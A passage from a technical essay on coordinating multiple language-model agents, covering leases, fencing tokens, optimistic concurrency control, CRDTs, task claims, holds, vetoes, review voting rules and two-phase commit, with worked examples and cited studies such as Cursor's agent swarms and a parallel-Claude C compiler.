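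The control program can avoid this by renewing a short lease every few seconds while the model generates text. A slow model call then doesn't make the lease expire, but if the control program crashes, the renewals stop and the file soon becomes free. However, the renewals show only that the control program is running. If the agent has moved on to another task without releasing the file, the control program may keep renewing the lease for hours, blocking other agents just as an ordinary lock would. A limit on the number of renewals would help, but whoever sets it has to guess how long the work should take.

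Leases also depend on clocks. Gray and Cheriton explain that if the server's clock runs too fast, or the holder's too slowly, the server may let another client write while the holder still treats its lease as valid. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary messages. A language model has no clock and has access to the time only if it appears in the context window, so the control program has to track when a lease expires.

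### Fencing tokens

Even with perfect clocks, an agent may send a write after its lease has run out. Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lease. The agent sends its number with every request, and the file server refuses any request with a lower number than one it has already seen. Here is how this works if A has a 60-second lease and makes a 90-second model call:

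| Time | Event | Highest token the file server has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A gets a 60-second lease on utils.py with token 33 and reads the file | 33 |
| 2 s | A's model starts a 90-second call | 33 |
| 60 s | A's lease expires, and nothing has renewed it | 33 |
| 65 s | B gets a lease with token 34 and reads the file | 34 |
| 85 s | B writes its new version with token 34, and the server accepts it | 34 |
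| 92 s | A's model finishes, and A sends its version with token 33 | 34 |
| 92 s | The server refuses A's write, because 33 is lower than 34 | 34 |

Without the tokens, A's version would have replaced B's at 92 seconds, even though the lock service had correctly given only one agent a valid lease at a time. Kleppmann notes that HBase, a database system, once had this bug. In his example, the pause comes from garbage collection, in which a program stops to free memory. Such pauses are normally short, though some have lasted minutes. An agent can pause for a minute or more as an ordinary part of its work.

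B needs to send its token with its read as well as its write. Suppose the server checked tokens only on writes, and A's model finished at 75 seconds instead of 92. The server would not yet have received token 34, so it would accept A's version. B, which had read the file at 65 seconds, would then overwrite A's work at 85 seconds. Kleppmann therefore advises using tokens for every access to the resource under the lock.

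The tokens depend on order rather than time, so they are less strict than a deadline. If no other agent had taken the file after A's lease expired, the server would have accepted A's late write. That would have been correct, because no other agent's work was at risk.

The server has to check the write itself. It would be simpler for A's control program to check that the lease is still valid just before it sends the write, and this would have caught the problem in the table. But Kleppmann shows that this can't be a complete solution, because the program may pause or the network may delay the message after the check.

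Not every server can compare tokens. Kleppmann's post criticized Redlock, a method for taking a lease from several servers at once, and its designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, wrote a reply (antirez, 2016). He agreed that a lock that never expires is useless, but objected that people often use locks because they have no other control over the resource. The lock may protect a physical object or a service that someone else runs, and neither will compare tokens. He also argued that when the resource does allow a check, the tokens don't have to be in order. An agent can mark the file with a long random number when it starts and write only if that number is still there. By the 65-second point in the timeline, B's mark would have replaced A's, so A's write would have failed. This works as long as the server does the comparison and the write as a single step.

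The first of these objections is more serious for AI agents because they do so much through outside services. A developer can send all requests to these services through a gateway that checks the tokens, and the gateway would stop A's late request in the example above. But it can't stop a request that the network delays after the gateway has passed it on. For an irreversible action, such as a payment, a lease and a gateway reduce the risk of two agents acting at once but don't remove it.

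The rest of the dispute concerned whether the lock service itself can fail. With five Redlock servers, for example, an agent holds the lease if at least three grant it. Suppose A gets it from servers 1, 2 and 3. If the clock on server 3 then jumps forward, A's lease ends early there, and B can get a lease from servers 3, 4 and 5, so both agents have a majority. antirez answered that administrators can prevent such jumps, though he accepted that Redlock should use a type of clock that doesn't jump. Kleppmann stood by his conclusion that anyone who needs a lock for correctness should use a system whose safety doesn't depend on timing.

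### When agents manage their own locks

All these methods assume that programs request and release locks as coded. A language-model agent has to remember to do so, and its memory of the lock is text in its context window. When the context grows too long, many control programs replace the older parts with a summary. If the summary omits that the agent has locked utils.py, the agent no longer has any reason to release the file. This can happen more often in longer runs.

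Some locks exist only as instructions. For example, a prompt may tell agents to look at a file called LOCK.txt, write their name in it if it is empty, and delete the name when they finish. This can fail even if every agent obeys:

1. A reads LOCK.txt and finds it empty.
2. B reads LOCK.txt and finds it empty.
3. A writes its name.
4. B writes its name over A's.

Each agent now treats the lock as its own. This is the same lost update as in utils.py, but in the lock itself. Checking whether the lock is free and taking it have to be a single operation. Many systems offer one, for instance a command that creates a file only if it doesn't already exist. The agent has to use such an operation, but the prompt above doesn't include that instruction.

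Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, had many of these problems when it ran large groups of agents on one project. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes the company's first design. All the agents were equals and shared a file that listed who was doing what. Each agent looked at the file, chose a task and updated its own status, and a lock was supposed to stop two agents from taking the same task.

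Agents held the lock too long or didn't release it. Some failed while holding it, some requested it when they already had it, and some changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

We can estimate how long the agents held the lock. Suppose an agent working alone spends w minutes of each task without the lock and h minutes holding it, so it finishes a task every w + h minutes. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so a group of any size can finish at most one task every h minutes and can never do the work of more than (w + h)/h agents. For that limit to be two or three, agents must have held the lock for between a third and a half of the time each task took. The estimate is rough, because Lin gives no timings and locks that nobody released would also have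 slowed the group down. But it is a very long time to hold a lock that was only meant to protect a list of tasks.

The same formula shows how much a group can gain by keeping the model's reasoning outside the lock. Suppose each task takes 10 minutes of work without the lock. If an agent makes three 10-second model calls while holding the lock, the group can do the work of at most 21 agents. If a tool instead takes the lock, assigns the next free task and releases the lock within 10 milliseconds, the limit is about 60,000 agents.

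Most of the problems that Lin lists have well-known remedies:

| Problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| An agent fails while holding the lock | A lease, which expires by itself |
| An agent forgets to release the lock | A lease, or a control program that releases the lock when the task ends |
| An agent requests a lock that it already has | A lock service that recognises the holder and confirms the lock |
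| An agent changes the file without the lock | A server that refuses any write without a valid token |
| An agent holds the lock for too long | A tool that takes and releases the lock within a single call |

Lin doesn't report whether Cursor tried any of these. The post is therefore good evidence that agents are unreliable when they manage locks themselves, which fits Yang and colleagues' view that the system should do it for them. It is much weaker evidence against locks in general. The post is also a company's own account, without a controlled comparison, and the agents ran on models from 2025.

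The last remedy in the table works for a list of tasks but not for editing a file, where a lock has to last from the read to the write. The agent can either hold the lock while it thinks or work without one and have the system check, before saving the edit, whether the file has changed since the agent read it. Cursor switched to the second method, which Lin found simpler and more robust. It later also replaced its equal-status agents with planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out without coordinating with one another. Lin reports that hundreds of workers can push changes to the same branch with few conflicts.

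## Can agents share work without locks?

Cursor gave up locks because its agents spent most of their time waiting for one another. The alternatives differ in how much they let agents' work overlap. The strictest gives each agent its own files, and the loosest lets all agents edit one document at the same time.

### Separate files

If agent A may edit only utils.py and agent B may edit only main.py, neither can overwrite the other's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tells the agents in a team to divide files this way. No agent has to wait, but someone has to know in advance which files each task will need, as with a fixed locking order.

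Agents also read files they don't edit. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reads utils.py and then writes code in main.py that calls the function f_A. Meanwhile, another agent renames the function to func_A. The two agents never write to the same file, but main.py now calls a function that doesn't exist.

That error appears as soon as someone runs the program. Lyu and colleagues recorded a less obvious one on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. A faulty update had left several services with a bad image (the packaged program that a service runs). Agent A had to find and repair all the affected services. Agent B had to create a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later receive a little of the live traffic, and give it the service's current image.

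1. A lists the services with the bad image. The canary doesn't exist yet.
2. B reads the service's image, which is still the bad one.
3. B creates the canary with the bad image.
4. A repairs every service on its list.

Both agents reported success. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had finished first, A would have found the canary and repaired it. Because they overlapped, the bad image stayed in the canary, where nobody would notice it until live traffic arrived. A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, so their writes were already separate and dividing them up could not have helped.

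### Private copies

Each agent can instead get its own copy of the whole project, usually as a branch in the version control software Git, and merge its changes when it finishes. This protects agents from one another's half-finished edits. Yang and colleagues cite a test of CAID, a system of this kind, in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3% and a single agent scored 57.2%. Agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly worse than the single agent.

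The conflicts come at the merge, and their number grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose a project has 200 files and ten agents each edit five of them at random. The probability that B avoids all five of A's files is

(195/200) × (194/199) × (193/198) × (192/197) × (191/196) ≈ 0.88.

But ten agents form 45 pairs, so on average more than five pairs will have a file in common. For all ten to have no files in common, the third agent has to avoid ten files, the fourth 15, and so on up to the tenth, which has to avoid 45. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 0.2% chance that no two agents share a file.

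Real edits also cluster, because most new features need an entry in the same few files, such as the settings or the main menu, and related tasks tend to involve the same code. Suppose ten popular files attract half the edits. Each agent edits each popular file with probability 1/4 and each of the other 190 files with probability 1/76, so it still edits five files on average. Two agents now have no files in common only 51% of the time, and all ten agents avoid any overlap about once in five million attempts.

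Two agents can edit the same file without a conflict if they change different lines, so these figures overstate how often merges conflict. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) measured actual conflicts by replaying merges for pairs of pull requests that agents had open at the same time, one pair per project. Of 601 pairs from the same coding product, 19.8% conflicted. That rate is higher than the 12% chance that two agents in the random example share even a file, though the projects vary too much for a close comparison. Of 115 pairs from different products, 41.7% conflicted. Only 122 of the 2,807 projects had pairs from different products, so the higher rate may come from something unusual about those projects. *AgenticFlict* (2026), which merged single pull requests with each project's main version, found conflicts in 27.67%, most of them small and a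 few very large.

Nearly 42% of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues found were about whether a file should exist or what a new file should contain. In 26.8% of all conflicts, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, and in 15.1%, both had created the same new file with different contents. The arithmetic above leaves out new files.

Git detects only conflicts in the text, and code that merges cleanly can still be incompatible, as happened in Anthropic's game swarms. Xu and colleagues didn't test for such faults, so they regard their rates as lower bounds. Some shared resources can't be copied, so agents that repair a running Kubernetes cluster or a company's live database have to work on the original.

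### Optimistic concurrency control

Optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson proposed for databases in 1981, lets everyone work without locks and looks for conflicts just before saving.

1. The agent reads what it needs, and the system records which version of each item it read.
2. The agent's changes go into a private buffer that nobody else can see.
3. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anyone has changed the items that it read.
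4. If nobody has, the system saves all the changes in a single step. Otherwise it discards them, and the agent starts again.

Suppose agents A and B both read version 7 of utils.py. A saves first, which creates version 8. The system then refuses B's changes because B read version 7, so B reads the file again and adds its correction to A's version. Neither agent waits and no update is lost, but B's first model call is wasted.

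*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) adapts this method to agents in a system called STORM. When STORM refuses an agent's write, it sends the agent the file's current contents, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of any other files the agent read that have since changed. The agent can then revise its plan without reading everything again. It also gets a short reservation on the file, in effect a brief lock, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

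The check has to cover everything the agent relied on, including files it only read, which is difficult for the system to track. Lyu and colleagues mention S-Bus, a system that tried to use agents' web requests to reconstruct what they had read. In one test, 74% of the reads never appeared in those requests. Agents also search whole projects to find a few relevant lines, so a full list of their reads includes much that is irrelevant.

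*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) therefore compares different conditions for accepting a write. Suppose agent B reads settings.py to learn that a server uses port 9000, and another agent then adds a comment to the file. A system that rejects B's write if anything has changed will make B start again, and so will one that checks only the files B read. A system that checks only whether the port is still 9000 will let B continue. But somebody has to specify the right condition, and the system will miss any problem that condition doesn't cover.

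Long tasks are much more likely to fail the check. Suppose writes that conflict with an agent's task arrive at random, once every 20 minutes on average. A task that takes T minutes then passes with probability e^(−T/20), which is 95% for a one-minute task and 5% for a one-hour task. The agent would need about 20 attempts on average to complete the one-hour task.

After Cursor replaced its locks with optimistic control, its agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor blames the lack of hierarchy among the agents, since none of them took responsibility for the hard parts. The optimistic check may also have contributed, because it is least likely to reject small changes. In a later post, Cursor adds that optimistic control reduced overhead but did not end the agents' confusion.

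### The case for concurrency control, and the trouble with rollback

Yang and colleagues think the choice between locks and optimistic control depends on how often agents want the same resource and on whether waiting is worse than starting again. They mainly argue that developers should build some form of control into the system instead of relying on capable models to sort out conflicts in conversation. With enough agents, some conflict is almost certain however good the model is, as the 200-file example also suggests. Negotiation uses tokens too, and nobody can inspect or debug a rule that exists only in a model's weights.

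Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument. They blame stale reads and inconsistent state for the 36.9% of failures that MAST classifies as misalignment between agents. But that category includes agents withholding information, which could happen even if only one agent worked at a time. The CAID test is more convincing because it compared agents with and without separate copies.

Cancelling an agent's work after a conflict is hard because the system has to restore the agent's context, its unfinished reasoning and everything it has changed outside itself. The context is the easiest to restore, because a control program can cut the text back to an earlier point and may be able to reuse the model's stored calculations for the text that remains. But this doesn't undo the agent's outside actions, and it may make things worse, because an agent that has lost the record of sending an email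 may send it again.

A private buffer solves this only if the agent can finish its work before anything takes effect, which it often can't. An agent repairing a server, for example, has to restart it and look at the result before choosing the next step. Lyu and colleagues therefore argue that optimistic control fails on live systems, as two-phase locking does after a deadlock. Both methods are also inefficient for long runs, because agents must either hold locks for minutes or hours or discard that much work after a conflict.

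### CoAgent

Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, relies on something that a database program can't do. A language model can judge whether a change matters to its plan and repair only the affected part. The protocol works as follows:

1. At the start, the system puts the agents in a fixed order. The final result has to be one that they could have produced by working one after the other in this order.
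2. Agents act only through tools that declare what they read and write. Before a tool changes something, it saves whatever it would need to undo the change. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first makes a copy.
3. When an agent reads something, the system hides any changes by agents that come later in the order.
4. Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent changes something after a later agent has already changed it, the system undoes the later change, applies the earlier one and then reapplies the later one. If the later change simply replaced the old value, the system leaves it in place and only records the earlier one.
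5. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, the system adds a notification to the later agent's context before its next model call. That agent decides whether its plan depended on the old value and redoes only the actions that did.
6. An action that no tool can undo, such as a payment, has to wait until every earlier agent has finished.

The fixed order prevents endless corrections. Suppose x and y are both 8. A has to set x to half of y, and B has to set y to half of x. If each agent hears about the other's changes, A sets x to 4, B sets y to 2, A changes x to 1, and so on forever. If only B hears about A's changes, the agents stop at x = 4 and y = 2, the same result as if A had finished before B started.

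In the canary example, A comes first. When A repaired the service that B had copied, the system notified B. B read the image again, saw that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's change. The other methods in the test either left the wrong image in place or took much longer:

| Method | Canary task | Correct canary? | Average speed on ten workloads | Average token cost |
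|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 | About 1 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 | Higher |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Without coordination, agents produced a correct result in 13% of trials. CoAgent came within about 5% of the correctness of agents working one at a time and kept most of the speed of agents that didn't coordinate.

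These results are good, but the test was narrow. Lyu and colleagues built each of the ten workloads by hand so that two agents would conflict, and ran each one ten times per method with a single model, DeepSeek v4 flash. The test can't show how CoAgent would perform with 50 agents, or whether it would be worth using where conflicts are rare. CoAgent's guarantee holds only if agents judge the notifications correctly, and in five of the 100 trials, an agent wrongly decided that a change didn't matter to its task. A file server that compares version numbers doesn't depend on the model's judgement in this way.

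CoAgent also can't let agents run arbitrary commands, because it can't track what those commands read or change. Lyu and colleagues therefore added a second agent that builds tools on request. On 71 Kubernetes tasks, it built 25 tools, and the agent that used them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tools' hints about what to look for, so the result isn't evidence for the protocol itself.

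*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) still recommends that agents take a lock before they read whenever a wasted model call would be worse than a missed contribution. But in its test with an editor and a reviewer, an agent that couldn't get the lock gave up its change. The reviewer's change was lost in every session, and an optimistic method did no better.

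### Data that merges automatically

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure whose copies can always merge without anyone resolving a conflict. The simplest is a set that only grows. If agent A's copy contains notes 1 and 2 and agent B's contains notes 2 and 3, the merged set contains all three. Merging copies in a different order, or merging the same copy twice, gives the same result. Copies that have received the same additions are identical.

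*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains how Amazon's shopping cart used this idea even though customers also remove items. The servers keep one growing set of added items and another of deleted items, and the cart contains whatever is in the first set but not the second. Checkout is harder, because a server may receive the checkout message before the customer's last addition. One solution is for the customer's browser to send a list of all its earlier changes with the checkout message, so the server can wait for any that are missing.

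The general rule is the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program can run on several machines without coordination and still give consistent results if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that extra information never makes it withdraw a conclusion. In symbols, a program P is monotonic if P(S) ⊆ P(T) for all sets of inputs S ⊆ T.

Suppose ten agents each search part of a project for calls to parse_config. The first to find one can announce that the function is in use, since no later report can change that. But no agent can conclude that the function is unused until all ten have reported, and waiting for all ten is a form of coordination. An agent that deletes the function after nine reports may break the program.

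The original proof covered only certain kinds of database queries. In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) extends it to programs that may have several acceptable results. He argues that the purpose of coordination is to make commitments, which are decisions that permanently rule out another outcome. In his example, three people vote for a or b. If the first two both choose a, anyone who has seen those votes can announce the winner, because the third can't change it. If the first two disagree, closing the polls is a commitment, because it rules out a win the third vote could still produce.

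It is hard to know how much work meets the condition. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) reports that 42% of 13,417 tasks from a database of human occupations are monotonic when divided among agents, but a language model classified the tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) applies the theorem to a shared notebook that Ou, Vaduguru and Fried gave to agents planning trips. The agents could add notes but not edit them. With the notebook and another agent to direct the discussion, 25% of the plans passed, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the agents needed no locks because the notebook only grew, but that they would have needed some form of coordination to edit one another's notes.

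Agents can add notes to a shared notebook without locks, but they may still use the notebook in ways that aren't monotonic. If an agent books a hotel because it sees no note about one, it relies on the absence of information, and two agents that read the notebook at the same time may both make a booking. Corrections cause a similar problem. An agent can add "note 4 is wrong" without deleting anything, but another agent may already have bought a ticket because of note 4. Agents with identical notebooks may also reach different conclusions, because a language model's answer can depend on the order of the notes or on chance.

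### CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested how well automatic merging works for code. One agent wrote the outline of a small web application with gaps marked TODO. Up to five others then filled the gaps in a shared document, where they could see one another's edits. Pugachev ran six tasks 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence, using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
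|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

Overall, working in parallel was 13.1% slower. Pugachev points out that the parallel agents took less time per character in five of the six tasks, and attributes the slowdowns to the extra code they wrote. That may well be right, but users have to wait for the finished application, and longer code helps them only if it is better. Claude, which also graded the results, gave the parallel versions higher marks for performance and lower marks for code quality, but no human checked its grades.

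Every document merged successfully, as a CRDT guarantees, but the guarantee covers only the text. Two agents can declare the same variable twice, or expect different types of data from the same function, and their edits will still merge. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on CRDTs in general, that copies can agree on a wrong result. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5–10% had conflicts of this kind, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. The overall rate can't be lower than both of these, so the true rate is unclear.

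CodeCRDT also needs each TODO to go to only one agent, which is a commitment in Hellerstein's sense. An agent writes its name next to the TODO, waits 50 milliseconds and starts work if its name is still there. If agents A and B write their names at once, the CRDT eventually keeps the same name in every copy. But in Pugachev's measurements, half of updates take more than 50 milliseconds to arrive, and 5% take more than 200. If the CRDT keeps B's name but the update reaches A's copy too late, A still sees its own name after the wait, and both agents write the same code. A central server could prevent this by assigning each TODO only once.

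## How do claims, holds and vetoes divide work and stop mistakes?

CodeCRDT's agents claimed a TODO by writing their names next to it, but two agents could still do the same one. A reliable claim needs a way to decide between rivals, such as letting whoever hands out the work choose who does it.

### The Contract Net Protocol

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed such a scheme for networks of computers with no shared memory and no central controller. For each task, one computer (a "node") is the manager, which monitors the work and uses the result, and another is the contractor, which does the work. The process has four steps:

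1. Announcement: the manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. Bid: an idle node compares the announcements it is eligible for and bids on one.
3. Award: the manager chooses a bidder and sends it the details. It can do this before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
4. Report: the contractor sends back the result.

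A contractor can also split its task and become the manager of the parts.

Smith's example is a network that maps road traffic. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it acts as a manager and announces the task of collecting them. Only nodes with sensors in area A may bid, and they must list their position and sensors. Node 42 offers three sensors and becomes a contractor when node 25 gives it a contract for two of them. Managers in this network select bids for a good spread of sensors, while contractors select the nearest manager. A contractor therefore waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline to bid, in case a closer one announces a task.

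Bids are binding, and a node can have several open at once, so it may win several tasks and have to do them one after another while other nodes are idle. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, but this would take at least one more message per award. If no node bids, the manager can request immediate replies, and nodes then report that they are busy, ineligible or ranking other tasks higher. The manager can repeat the announcement later if they are all busy, or relax the eligibility conditions if they are all ineligible.

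When a contractor fails, its manager announces the task again. As with locks, a contractor that has gone silent may be slow rather than failed, so two contractors may end up doing the same work. Smith recommends the protocol for tasks that split into fairly independent parts, where duplicate work wastes effort but does little other harm.

Several recent designs apply these steps to language-model agents. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), bids include the agent's confidence and its estimate of how long the task will take. In *LLM-X* (2026), the manager can be set to take the first valid offer, wait for a limited number of offers, or collect them all. But these bids are less informative than Smith's, which could state facts such as whether a node had a certain sensor. *COALESCE* (2025) points out that the skills of language-model agents are often qualitative and their results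 uncertain. If an agent says it is 90% confident of fixing a bug, the manager can't check that in advance. Ten copies of one model with the same prompt will also probably send very similar bids. Picking one still prevents duplicate work, but the manager could have done that without asking for bids.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Agents can also claim tasks without a manager. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler. Each agent had its own copy of the project. Whenever an agent's session ended, a control program started a new one with a fresh context, and the agent chose its own task.

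To claim a task, an agent added a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder called current_tasks. It deleted the file after merging its work. Git rejects an agent's changes until that agent has fetched everything the others have published. So if two agents claimed the same task, the second to publish had to fetch the latest changes, which included the other agent's file, and then choose another task.

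Git enforces only the order of the two claims. B could still work on the task after seeing A's file, so the claim is advisory. Claims also fail if the agents give the same task different names, because a file called if_parser.txt doesn't collide with parse_if_statement.txt. Identical agents tend to pick identical names, which may help here but isn't reliable.

The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could resolve them. He didn't compare this way of claiming tasks with any other, so the project shows only that a very simple method can be good enough for a large piece of work.

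The method worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, a single huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this by creating separate tasks. He used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If the kernel failed, the agent could narrow down the fault by giving some of those files to GCC as well. Each agent had a different selection of files, so the agents found different bugs.

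Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search. A random selection can easily miss such a pair. If the agents' compiler handles a random tenth of the files, for instance, it will handle both files in a given pair only about once in 100 selections.

### Shared task lists

Claude Code has a built-in way for agents to claim tasks. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a team's lead agent creates a list of tasks, each of which is pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign a task, or an agent that has finished its work can claim the next free one. The system locks a file during the claim so that two agents can't take the same task. Tasks can also depend on one another. If the tests for a new feature depend on its code, no agent can claim the tests until another has marked the code as completed.

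Agents sometimes forget to mark a finished task as complete, and the tasks that depend on it stay blocked. Letting the claim expire, the usual remedy for a forgotten lock, could make another agent repeat finished work. Anthropic instead advises the user to check whether the work is done and correct the task list.

A list is also of little use for work that people started elsewhere. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a team that had agents handle this problem. Some agents read a backlog, checked whether anyone was working on each item, and rated the difficulty of those that had no owner. Other agents then took the easy and medium ones.

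### What a hold or a veto has to specify

Claims settle who does a task, but sometimes nobody should do it. Suppose agent A wants to delete an old database, customers_2019, because it seems unused, but agent B needs it for a monthly report. B can put a hold on the database before anyone proposes to delete it, or veto A's proposal. METR reports that the agents on the July 2026 message board had norms for both.

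B has to state exactly what the message forbids. "Hold on customers_2019" might rule out reading the database, which would stop harmless work. "Do not delete customers_2019" still allows A to rename it, which would make B's report fail just as deletion would.

The agents also need to know who may object. If only the database's owner may object, B can't protect a database it depends on but doesn't own. If any agent may object, a single misinformed agent can stop all the others.

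A hold, like a lock, needs some way to end if B stops running, though expiry is riskier for a hold than for a lease. Another agent can start work after a lease expires, and fencing tokens can protect that work from the earlier holder. But if B's hold expires, A may delete the database even though B still needs it. It would be safer for the system to ask the owner or a person what to do when a hold expires. A veto needs a similar rule about when A may make the same proposal again, because otherwise A can repeat it until B misses one.

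B normally lifts its own hold, but someone else has to be able to lift it if B is gone. A can't be allowed to lift it on its own authority, because the hold would then restrain A only for as long as A chose.

Claude Code has an enforced veto. A developer can attach a small program, called a hook, that runs whenever an agent marks a task as completed. If the hook returns a certain code, the system blocks the completion and sends the agent an explanation. For example, a hook could run the project's tests and reject any task that breaks them. Hooks can also block the creation of new tasks.

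An agent in "plan mode" is supposed to wait for the lead to approve its plan before editing anything, but Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so this step isn't a veto. The agent's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, and if a check requires a person's answer, another agent can't give it.

### One objection or a majority?

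When several agents review a proposal, they can let a harmful action go ahead or block a harmless one. Three common rules trade off these errors differently. Unanimity requires every agent to approve, majority rule requires more than half to approve, and a single-objector rule lets the action go ahead unless an agent objects.

Unanimity and the single-objector rule give the same result if everyone answers. If someone doesn't, unanimity counts the silence as a no, while the single-objector rule counts it as a yes.

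Suppose three agents review A's plan to delete a database. Each fails to answer 20% of the time. Those that answer wrongly approve a harmful deletion 30% of the time and wrongly object to a harmless one 10% of the time. If the agents' errors and silences are all independent, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful deletion goes ahead | Harmless deletion blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1.4% | 62.7% |
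| Majority (two of the three approve) | 14.5% | 19.1% |
| Single objector | 8.5% | 22.1% |

For example, a reviewer approves a harmful deletion with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so all three approve it with probability 0.24³, or 1.4%. Requiring unanimous approval is the safest rule for irreversible actions, but here it would also stop most harmless deletions, mainly because almost half the time at least one reviewer doesn't answer.

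Assuming that reviewers err independently is probably too optimistic when they are copies of one model. If all three either recognise the danger together or miss it together, a harmful deletion goes ahead about 31% of the time under the single-objector rule, instead of 8.5%. Using different models, or giving the reviewers different information, might therefore help more than adding another copy.

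### Two-phase commit

Databases have long had a protocol in which every participant must agree. Suppose three agents each run one service, and all three services have to switch to a new message format together. If only two switch, they can't communicate with the third. In two-phase commit, as Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe it, a separate program called the coordinator handles the decision:

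1. One agent does everything short of switching and tells the coordinator that it is prepared.
2. The coordinator asks the other two to prepare.
3. Each of them either prepares and says so, or aborts.
4. If all three are prepared, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells them to switch. Otherwise it tells them all to abort.

An agent can stop the whole operation until it reports that it is prepared. By reporting, it gives up this right and promises to accept the coordinator's decision. If an agent doesn't answer in time, the coordinator aborts, so a crash has the same effect as a refusal.

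A coordinator crash is worse, because if it happens after all three agents have said that they are prepared, none of them can tell what the coordinator decided. An agent can't switch, because the coordinator may have decided to abort, and it can't abort, because the coordinator may already have told another agent to switch. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) gives the example of a coordinator and a second site that both crash after a third site has voted. The third site has to wait until one of them recovers and keep its locks in the meantime, which may hold up unrelated work. The protocol stays safe, in that no site commits while another aborts, but it doesn't guarantee liveness.

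Skeen showed that an extra stage can prevent this. The coordinator tells every site that all the votes were yes, and orders them to commit only after they have acknowledged this. No site can then commit before the others have received that message, so the surviving sites can always reach a safe decision. But Skeen's proof assumes that the network never fails and can reliably tell a crashed site from a slow one, which real networks usually can't do.

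Gray and Lamport criticise earlier attempts to replace a failed coordinator for not explaining what a participant should do if two programs both claim to be the coordinator. Their own protocol, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as F + 1 of them do, so three coordinators can survive the loss of one, and five the loss of two. Ordinary two-phase commit is the case F = 0. A majority of coordinators only settles what the participants have decided, so it can't overrule a participant that refuses. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) suggests dealing with crashed participants by making each participant a group of machines that can survive the loss of a member.

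These guarantees also assume that a failed participant just stops, without doing anything wrong or forgetting what it has promised. Language-model agents can make both mistakes. For example, an agent might report that it is prepared, lose this fact when the control program shortens its context, and then change its service again before the coordinator decides. The control program should therefore store the promise and block such changes until the decision arrives.

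### When silence counts as consent

Two-phase commit treats silence as a refusal. Agents that share a message board often find it easier to treat it as consent. For example, an agent might announce that it will delete customers_2019 in five minutes unless someone objects. This is safe only if anyone who would object reads the announcement in time.

Suppose there are k possible objectors, each of which checks the board every T minutes, and A waits for w minutes, where w is no longer than T. If A's announcement comes at a random point in an objector's cycle, the time until that objector's next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The objector therefore reads the announcement in time with probability w/T and misses it with probability 1 − w/T. If the objectors' cycles are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − w/T)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one reads it is

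P = 1 − (1 − w/T)ᵏ.

With three objectors that each check every ten minutes, this gives:

| Time A waits | Chance that at least one objector reads the announcement |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27.1% |
| 5 minutes | 87.5% |
| 8 minutes | 99.2% |
| 10 minutes | 100% |

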